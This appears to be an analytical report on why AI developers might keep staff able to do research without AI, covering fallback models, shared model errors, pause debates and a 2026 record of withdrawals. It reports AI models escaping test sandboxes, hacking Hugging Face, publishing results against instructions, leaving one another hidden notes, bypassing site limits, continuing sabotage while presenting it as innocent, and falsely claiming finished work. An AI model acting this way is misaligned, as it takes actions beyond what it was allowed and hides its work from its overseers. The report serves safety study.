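| Supplier's outage or refusal | Usable if the developer holds the weights | Usable if the rival does not depend on the same supplier | Usable |
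| Order naming particular models | Usable if the order omits it | Usable if the order omits it | Usable if the order omits it |
| Limit on capability | Usable below the limit | Usable below the limit | Usable below the limit |
| Ban on all AI research assistance | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable |

Fallback models are most useful in outages and supplier disputes. A customer cut off by one company can switch to another, and no supplier can withdraw an open-weight model that runs on the customer's own machines. After an attack, a fallback model is only as safe as the place where the developer stored it, because an intruder who could alter the current weights might have altered the old ones too.

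A deliberate slowdown of research is harder to prepare for. If regulators banned only the most capable models, researchers could fall back on older ones. But regulators who wanted to slow research substantially would have little reason to allow a fallback that preserved most of the benefit of AI assistance. Under a complete ban, any research would have to be done without AI.

Flaws that several models share are the hardest to deal with, because a developer may not know which models have them. Models often learn from other models' outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. All three release open-weight models. If a developer suspected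 a flaw in Claude and switched to one of these models, it might be using a model that had learned partly from Claude.

A fallback model might inherit Claude's fault through subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's text that has nothing to do with that trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated sentences. After training on the paraphrases, the student's preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it. Reading the training data would not have revealed the preference.

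This is a better reason to distrust a model's successors than to distrust every model trained on its outputs. In the original 2025 experiments, Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student started from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. A rival's model might therefore not pick up a trait that passed easily from one Claude model to the next. But it could still learn to write faulty code or reason badly by imitating examples.

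### How often different models make the same mistake

A fallback that has inherited nothing from the withdrawn model can still fail on the same problems. This matters most when staff use the fallback to recheck old work, since it will approve any mistake it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies with different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity rises with capability.

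More recent models show the pattern strongly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

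That last figure seems to favour an open-weight fallback, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows the trade-off. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

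Suppose a leading model has made 1,000 decisions, 80 of them wrong, and a second model checks them all. Under the formula, with Hossain and colleagues' averages, a rival of equal quality would catch about 32 of the 80 errors and wrongly dispute about 32 correct decisions. A small open-weight model would catch about 44 errors but wrongly dispute about 300 correct decisions, and people would have to sort through all the disputes. This calculation is only an illustration, and the best open-weight models are far better than the small ones in this experiment. Their errors may also be more closely correlated with those of the leading models, if the link between accuracy and shared error holds.

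Choosing a fallback model from another family gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the model used as a checker mattered as well as its independence, so coming from a different maker is not enough to make a model a good fallback.

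*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems and the same 7.9% of coding tasks. Switching between these models would not have solved any of those problems. The mathematics figure represents only 17 problems, so a few faulty answer keys would change it noticeably.

The closest experiment to checking research code is reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). It repeats a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-interception program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave that specification to coding agents running 23 models. They then used a million inputs to test the 48 programs that passed an initial screen. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with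 about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points, even though they were written by different companies' agents and in different programming languages.

But the experiment also gives some of the best evidence for fallback models. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Errors can coincide far more often than chance would predict and still differ enough for a second model to be useful.

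The correlation also depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that Claude's and Gemini's errors on forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers departed from a standard on 62 tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. A developer would learn more by planting known faults in its own code and seeing which models find them than from these figures.

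### Flaws that a stronger model has hidden

These studies measure accidental mistakes, but a misaligned model could deliberately hide a flaw where the likely checker is weak. The checker might then miss it, even if the two models rarely make the same mistakes by accident. The developer's own older models would be the easiest to fool, because the suspect model may have worked with them or learned from their outputs. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-3 read every line of code Agent-4 writes but are much less intelligent than Agent-4.

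A weaker model can still find signs of sabotage that it doesn't understand. In one fictional scenario, Agent-3 discovers that the stronger Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings, which suggests that Agent-4 had been putting some of its ability into doing them badly. The general method is sound, because a checker can run experiments on a suspect model without matching its intelligence.

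A fallback model could also avoid the search by rewriting a component from its specification. Staff would then run both versions on many inputs and investigate any differences in the results. This used to be too expensive for most software, but coding agents have made it cheap. It works well for a data filter or a scoring script, whose correct behaviour people can specify. The comparison would probably miss a backdoor triggered only by one rare phrase, since random tests are unlikely to include it, and it can't help if the specification itself is wrong.

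### Whether people fail differently

Supporters of a human reserve reply that people are the only fallback whose faults do not come from AI training. If a flaw lies in methods or data that every developer uses, switching models will not avoid it, but a person who learned the work independently might.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared programs that people wrote before AI assistants were common with programs that 14 AI models wrote for the same three problems. The researchers calculated how much less often a pair of programs failed together than one program failed alone. For one problem, when individual programs failed once in 100,000 tests on average, pairs of AI programs reduced failures by a factor of 119, pairs of human programs by a factor of 212, and mixed pairs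 of one human and one AI program by a factor of 407. Mixed pairs did best in almost all the comparisons, though these were small textbook problems and the estimates become unstable when failures are so rare.

People don't fail independently of one another either. The programmers in the 1986 experiment made many of the same mistakes as one another, and models learn from code that people wrote. Human review is still useful because people can make different errors from models and so may catch some that models miss, but their approval doesn't guarantee that the work is correct.

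People's advantage in catching errors that AI models share may also shrink as they learn more of their work from AI. Almeida and colleagues chose old programs because AI had not influenced them, and they warn that the collection does not represent present-day development, where people and models increasingly write code together. A researcher who learned to debug training runs from Claude's explanations may look for the faults Claude usually points out and overlook others. That influence would remain after Claude was withdrawn. A reserve meant to catch shared AI errors therefore needs some members who learned the work before AI assistance, or who have since practised it on problems and code that no model prepared.

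## The case for stopping research or accepting the loss

A fallback model won't help if regulators ban AI research assistance altogether, or if the developer suspects a flaw that every model it can obtain might share. Even then, a developer might reasonably decide against keeping a human reserve. One argument is that a company that can't trust its models should stop developing new ones, and a reserve would help it continue. Another is that people without AI are too slow to matter, so the company may as well wait until it has a usable model again. These objections conflict, because a reserve that achieves almost nothing can't do much to help a company keep competing.

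### Stopping when the models can't be trusted

In December 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, called for a pause. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to them. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small.

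Lifland's proposal suggests an objection to human reserves, though Lifland doesn't discuss them. A pause on training achieves little if research continues. In the group's model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A reserve that kept capabilities research going would therefore work against the purpose of a stop.

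*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that whenever a frontier model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same, and work would resume only when the models met agreed safety thresholds. The arrangement could be voluntary, contractual, run by a shared auditor or required by law. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to stop publishing related research, but were less certain that developers should stop the research itself.

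Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down but opposes a general pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI can turn out well. Amodei's reasons apply mainly to a pause across a whole industry or country. They are much weaker objections to one company halting its work for a few weeks because it has found evidence against its own model.

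### Work that remains during a stop

A developer that stops capabilities research still needs researchers. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, it must isolate the model and protect it from theft. It must also find out why the model failed, by testing its behaviour further or examining its internal workings, and then try to make it safer. If the developer distrusted its own agents, it would need someone else to do this work, as it would under Bowman's retraining plan.

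In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) raises the same issue in a different context. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because of the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But a company that stopped because it distrusted every model it had would need people to do this work, or it would largely waste the extra time.

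In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, notes that a company that drops out of the AI race can still publish safety research and could spend more of its resources on it. He thinks restrictions should leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research that AI carries out, so his essay supports continued safety work more than it supports research done without AI.

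Carlsmith also gives a rough idea of how fast that work would have to go. People die, and other disasters may happen, while the world waits for the benefits of safe superintelligence. He puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. That is a small reduction, and slow research might achieve it. However, the calculation assumes a pause that works perfectly everywhere and has no harmful side effects.

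A reserve would matter most in a short, sudden stop, since a slowdown of many years would give ordinary researchers time to relearn how to work without AI.

### Whether people alone are too slow

Carlsmith's earlier essay contains the most careful version of the argument that people are too slow. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), compares two ways of learning to build an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only path, people do all the core alignment research. On the other path, developers first build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and then use it for the rest of the work. He prefers the second path for these reasons:

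1. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
2. If people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could therefore also build an MVP by themselves.
3. Once they had an MVP, they would have faster and more plentiful researchers, so they could still finish the job.

The MVP path can therefore succeed whenever the humans-only path can, and it might succeed where people alone would fail. Carlsmith also expects it to be quicker, since he thinks an MVP is much easier to build than a superintelligence. He thinks it would be unwise to count on other ways out, such as an unexpectedly easy alignment problem or a long global pause.

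This is a good argument against planning to solve the whole alignment problem by hand, but a weaker one against a reserve, which Carlsmith doesn't discuss. On his account, people must first build the MVP with whatever weaker AI they have. A developer that withdraws its models because it distrusts them either doesn't have an MVP or can't tell whether it has one, so it is back at the stage where human work matters most. Carlsmith also says that the idea of getting alignment research out of AIs that are scheming against their developers should scare people, and that they should first look for a different plan. He adds in a note that, with extreme restraint on AI progress, it would make sense to go as far as possible with the most trustworthy labour, which would plausibly be human for a while.

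Ryan Greenblatt, as Transformer reports, says AI companies also worry that humanity will get "left in the dust" unless they hand safety work to AI once AI is improving itself. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which gives his own reasoning, suggests that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At that speed, one AI would do in a month what would take a person two and a half years, and a company could run many copies of it.

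Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that a rushed handover would pose huge risks and that having more time would be much better. He would also be content with a pause of several decades in which people worked on alignment, though he thinks this would be harder to achieve. He largely assumes that developers have dealt separately with the possibility that their AIs are scheming. That assumption is in doubt when a developer has withdrawn a model because it suspects misalignment.

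People also don't have to match AI's total output to answer a narrow question. Suppose, for illustration, that one person would need 60 working days to establish whether a suspect model tampered with a particular safety test. Six people could finish in two weeks. A model 30 times as fast as one person could finish in two days, but if it was the suspect, its answer would be very weak evidence. The argument from speed is much stronger against a reserve that tries to keep up a full alignment programme while AI elsewhere keeps improving.

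### Competitors that keep their models

A developer might accept slow research if it had no rivals, but its rivals could keep using their models. Transformer describes the leading developers as caught in a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, in which none seems willing to slow down unless the others do.

Suppose a developer withdraws its models for *T* months and its rivals don't, and that AI multiplies research output by *u*. If all its researchers work unaided, they complete the equivalent of *T*/*u* months of aided research, and the company falls

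*T*(1 − 1/*u*)

months behind. If it stops completely, it falls *T* months behind. With assumed values of 3 for *T* and 4 for *u*, it falls 2.25 months behind with unaided work and 3 months behind without it. Its entire staff, all in practice, would have saved it about three weeks. A small dedicated reserve would save far less, and the saving shrinks further as AI improves. A reserve is therefore a poor way of staying competitive through capabilities research. People who fear that it would let a company simply carry on can take some comfort from this.

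A competing developer could gain much more from a reserve if it shortened the withdrawal, because clearing or repairing the model a month earlier saves a full month of AI-assisted research. The worry about carrying on is serious here, because managers who were falling further behind every week would want the investigation to end quickly and find nothing. A developer could reduce the danger by limiting the reserve to diagnosis, security and alignment work during a stop, and by leaving the decision to resume to people who don't answer to the research managers. The limit would still depend on the company keeping to it, since researchers who can repair a training run can also start a new one.

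Relative speed matters much less if every developer has stopped, and Carlsmith argues that this may be easier to arrange than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. In his illustrative example, a country believes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which could easily outweigh the advantages of winning. Two countries that both believed this would each be content to go slowly as long as the other did, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. However, a government or company that doesn't believe in the danger would rush whatever the others did.

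Some signs suggest that developers would like to coordinate. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and who hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Expressing that hope is much easier than being the first to slow down. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to improve its standards encourages other companies to race as well as to adopt better practices.

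Even a successful agreement to bar AI from research could create a new kind of competition, in which the company with the best unaided researchers would move ahead. Some developers might keep a reserve for this reason, and regulators would then have to decide whether to ban unaided capabilities research too. That ban would be hard to enforce because, as Carlsmith notes, restrictions on research into algorithms are difficult to verify.

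### Staff who don't want to work without AI

A reserve also needs people willing to join it. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, a growing number of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that the study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and that 30–50% of them said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes affected who took part.

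This reluctance is a difficulty, but it doesn't show that an AI developer couldn't staff a reserve. The software developers in METR's study could turn down the work with little consequence, whereas a reserve would be part of a salaried job. Some researchers would probably also work without AI in an emergency even if they wouldn't for an experiment. A dedicated reserve needs only a few people who like working this way, but a rotating reserve needs nearly everyone to cooperate. The withheld tasks suggest that a rotating reserve might fail because people would save their hardest problems for weeks when they had AI and practise only on work they didn't mind doing by hand. Managers could prevent this by assigning the tasks themselves, though that would make the unaided weeks even less popular.

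### Human judgement when AI is available

The argument that people are too slow assumes that AI can do the research without them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute challenge this assumption in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that even when the models doing the work aren't scheming, automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. The difficulty lies in tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge unreliably, such as deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour when the stakes are high, or combining many results that might all be wrong for the same reason.

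They imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper is half as likely to get a reassuring result if the model is scheming as if it isn't. Ten independent results would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten papers would look reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The probability would then fall only to about 9%.

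People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes to be harder to find in research done by AI. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. There will be far more work to review, and AI researchers that share weights are more likely to make the same mistakes. Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

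An earlier essay, *Automation collapse* (Irving, Korbak and Hilton, 2024), reaches a related conclusion about AI-designed safety methods. It distinguishes three arrangements: people design the method and AI fills in the details; AI designs it and people check only the test results; or AI designs it and people check the reasoning as well. The second saves less human labour than it seems to, because people need some reason to believe that the tests would catch an unsafe result. If they work out that reason themselves, they are in effect using the first arrangement. If they rely on the AI's reasons, they have to understand and check them, as in the third. Either way, people still have to establish that the method is safe.

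This weakens the argument from speed, because human judgement could limit the pace of research even when AI is available. If a fraction *h* of the work must wait for people, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With *s* at 30 and *h* assumed to be 10%, research goes a little under 8 times as fast, not 30 times. Unaided people would still be far behind, but by much less than the speed of the models suggests. To get around this limit, Carlsmith suggests letting the models continue their research while people evaluate it and intervene only when they find a problem. That would save time, but later work could then build on results that nobody had yet judged.

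Neither work argues for research without AI. Bowkis and colleagues say that human judgement is systematically flawed on the tasks that worry them most, and the remedies they propose are better ways to train and supervise AI systems that do research. *Automation collapse* accepts that automation might make alignment research much faster. It recommends asking whether less automation would be enough, partly because a simpler scheme is easier to analyse and could use weaker models, which are less likely to be misaligned. Irving, a co-author of both, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

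The two works give developers a good reason to keep people who understand alignment research well enough to judge it, even if no model is ever withdrawn. But these people would be a reserve only if they also practised doing research without AI.

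## How often AI help is withdrawn, and for how long

No leading developer appears to have taken all AI help away from its researchers, even for a day. But during 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused training runs and restricted models that had misbehaved, and Anthropic also lost two models to a government order. Most of these interruptions lasted days or weeks, and researchers nearly always had another model to use. The record depends heavily on what the two companies chose to publish, so it probably leaves out some short or embarrassing cases.

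### Restrictions after models misbehaved

The most serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the OpenAI models was a research prototype more capable than anything the company had released. In its notice of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, cut off researchers' access to it, and imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".

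A wider restriction came closer to a real withdrawal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Agents can't run experiments without executing code, so this must have halted a good deal of automated research. OpenAI restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", though it doesn't say how many days this took, and then decided one workload at a time what could resume.

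On 7 August OpenAI added another restriction, this time because it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced a pause on all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later a significant number of these workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

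None of this removed AI from OpenAI's research. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and product work continued. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday dates from mid-August, when many of the restrictions were still in force.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had paused an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model kept looking for ways around obstacles where earlier models had given up. Staff told it to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published the results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that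 reviews a whole session rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the old sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases, so it restored limited access. Only a limited group had been using the model, so the pause probably disrupted little research.

Anthropic's restrictions were narrower. On 23 July it began reviewing records of its hacking tests and, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, stopped all such tests the same day. It later resumed them with better isolation and monitoring. In October it reported milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During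 Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) says the cut-off will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Researchers could still use Claude for all their other work.

Anthropic also used Claude to investigate Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At an assumed five minutes each, a person would have needed nearly 400 years of full-time work to review them. The search found no incident as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. But an earlier, smaller search by agents had missed a set of relevant transcripts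 and therefore one of those four incidents.

Hugging Face made a similar choice. Its security team was already reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models when OpenAI's staff got in touch. In both investigations, people relied on AI to get through all the material. A human reserve could not have replaced the AI, but people in the reserve could have rechecked a sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared.

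### Pauses in training

News reports often confuse withdrawals with pauses in training, which leave researchers with their existing models and have been both more common and longer.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives several examples. In February, after seeing signs of reward hacking, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. In April it froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated those only once staff had fixed them. After the summer's incidents it paused the riskier environments for several weeks.

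OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping".

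The longest announced delay is at Anthropic, which decided in November to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and still using existing models for it, so the delay doesn't show how the company would manage without Claude for that long.

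These pauses do show that a developer can move many staff to urgent work. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to help. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. A company could staff an emergency investigation the same way, but reassigned staff who can still use Claude are not a reserve for working without AI.

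### Anthropic's 14-day wait

As a pacing measure, Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step. He also wants legislation to require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend the wait.

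Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the promise is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. He calls this optimistic because there may be fewer generations and because he assumes no progress during the waits. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He believes a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and he wants the developers to stop.

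If anything, his arithmetic is too generous to Anthropic, because researchers will keep using older models to improve future ones during each wait. For the same reason, the wait is a very weak test of a human reserve. It delays an improvement but takes away nothing researchers already had. They can also use the new model for safety research, and they know in advance when the wait will end.

A longer wait would slow research more but wouldn't test unaided work any better, because researchers would still have the previous model. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would leave its capabilities researchers without the best model about 12% of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would raise that to between half and three-quarters of the time.

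The experiment could also test the controls needed to withdraw AI help. To keep its promise, Anthropic will have to decide which projects count as capabilities research, block the new model from them and check that nobody gets round the block. A developer that suddenly distrusted a model would need the same controls but would have much less time to set them up.

### Government orders, outages and refusals

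The clearest withdrawal on record followed a US government order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026 and disabled both models for all customers that day because, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026), it could not verify nationality in real time.

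Access returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Some American organisations had got Mythos 5 back sooner under a separate approval. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the government had spent the interval working with Anthropic on Fable (Fortune, 2026). The length of the withdrawal therefore depended on negotiations with officials, which research by Anthropic's staff could not have replaced.

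Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so its foreign researchers had to fall back on older versions of Claude rather than work without AI. The order's wording did not bar their American colleagues from the new models. Such an order can divide a research team by nationality, so a developer preparing for one should make sure that no essential task depends on one person's access to one model.

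Other cases involve customers more than developers. ChatGPT had an outage of more than ten hours in June 2025, and a research group with no alternative would have lost at most a day's work. That same month the coding company Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate, with no end date. Governments have cut off users too. Italy's ban made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month in 2023.

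The longest notice period followed a dispute over military uses of Claude. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the defence department six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government in court. Six months is long enough to choose another supplier and move the work across, so users given that much notice need not go without AI, even if the loss is permanent.

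Outages and refusals matter less to a developer with its own models, which it can often keep using internally while the public service is down. But it is still exposed to government orders, and it may rent computing power from companies that can have outages.

### How likely a long withdrawal for misalignment is

The chance of a long withdrawal for misalignment depends on how often a developer finds serious evidence that a model is misaligned, and how often it then stops using the model. Such evidence has become fairly common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos 5, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic paused some of its testing in response but did not withdraw Mythos 5.

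This restraint makes sense given what the companies believed had gone wrong. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Anthropic blamed recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, along with motivated reasoning that led the models to keep believing their surroundings were simulated. A company can limit reckless behaviour with better sandboxes and monitoring while it keeps using the model. But if it concluded that a model was secretly falsifying research, a better sandbox would not make the results trustworthy.

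The distinction is less clear in practice. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, and a score obtained that way is also a false research result. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff later disclosed that agents had spent months leaving one another notes on a message board the company didn't know about. That could reasonably have made researchers doubt months of earlier work, yet OpenAI kept using agents. The threshold for giving up AI help altogether seems to be very high.

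Direct tests for research sabotage are fairly reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Claude models in 297 simulated research scenarios and reports no case in which a model began to sabotage the work unprompted. The institute also gave the models tasks in which an earlier agent had already started to sabotage the research. Opus 4.7 never actively continued the sabotage, and the other three did so in between 3% and 7% of cases. Mythos Preview had the highest rate, and it often presented its work as innocent when its private reasoning showed otherwise.

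Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios doesn't rule out rare sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that a model sabotaged one task in 1,000 and that each scenario counted as one independent task. The chance of seeing no sabotage would be 0.999^297, or about 74%. If a company gave the same model 100,000 such tasks, it could expect about 100 acts of sabotage. The result is also less reassuring because all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and because developers have since moved on to stronger models.

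Developers are similarly cautious in their own reports. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes Anthropic's February report on sabotage, which covers harmful actions that models might take largely on their own initiative. Anthropic judged the risk low but not negligible. False alarms can also lead to withdrawals, so the chance of a withdrawal could be much higher than the chance of sabotage.

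Past experience can't establish the rate of withdrawal either. Suppose four developers have each relied heavily on agents for one year and none has withdrawn all of them. By the statistical rule of three, the rate could be as high as three withdrawals per developer every four years, at 95% confidence. It is probably much lower, given how the companies behaved in 2026, but the record is too short to confirm that.

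Short stoppages will probably become more frequent. OpenAI's monitors now alert its safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Each pause would normally stop one job and leave the other agents running. A long withdrawal of every model would require a much broader loss of trust, probably because the company had found deliberate deception and couldn't tell which older models shared the fault.

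### Which durations have a precedent

The table arranges the closest cases by length.

| Duration | Closest case | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | ChatGPT outage, June 2025 | Other suppliers' models |
| Unpublished, apparently short | OpenAI's halt to code-running models on research clusters, July 2026 | Models in other work |
| 14 days | Anthropic's promised wait before using new models for capabilities research | All older models |
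| 19 days | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic's other models |
| Open-ended | Anthropic's ban on live internet access in internal evaluations, October 2026 | Claude, without the live internet in those tests |
| Permanent, after six months' notice | Planned phase-out of Claude at the US defence department | Other suppliers' models |
| Any length, with no AI model at all | None at a leading developer | Not applicable |

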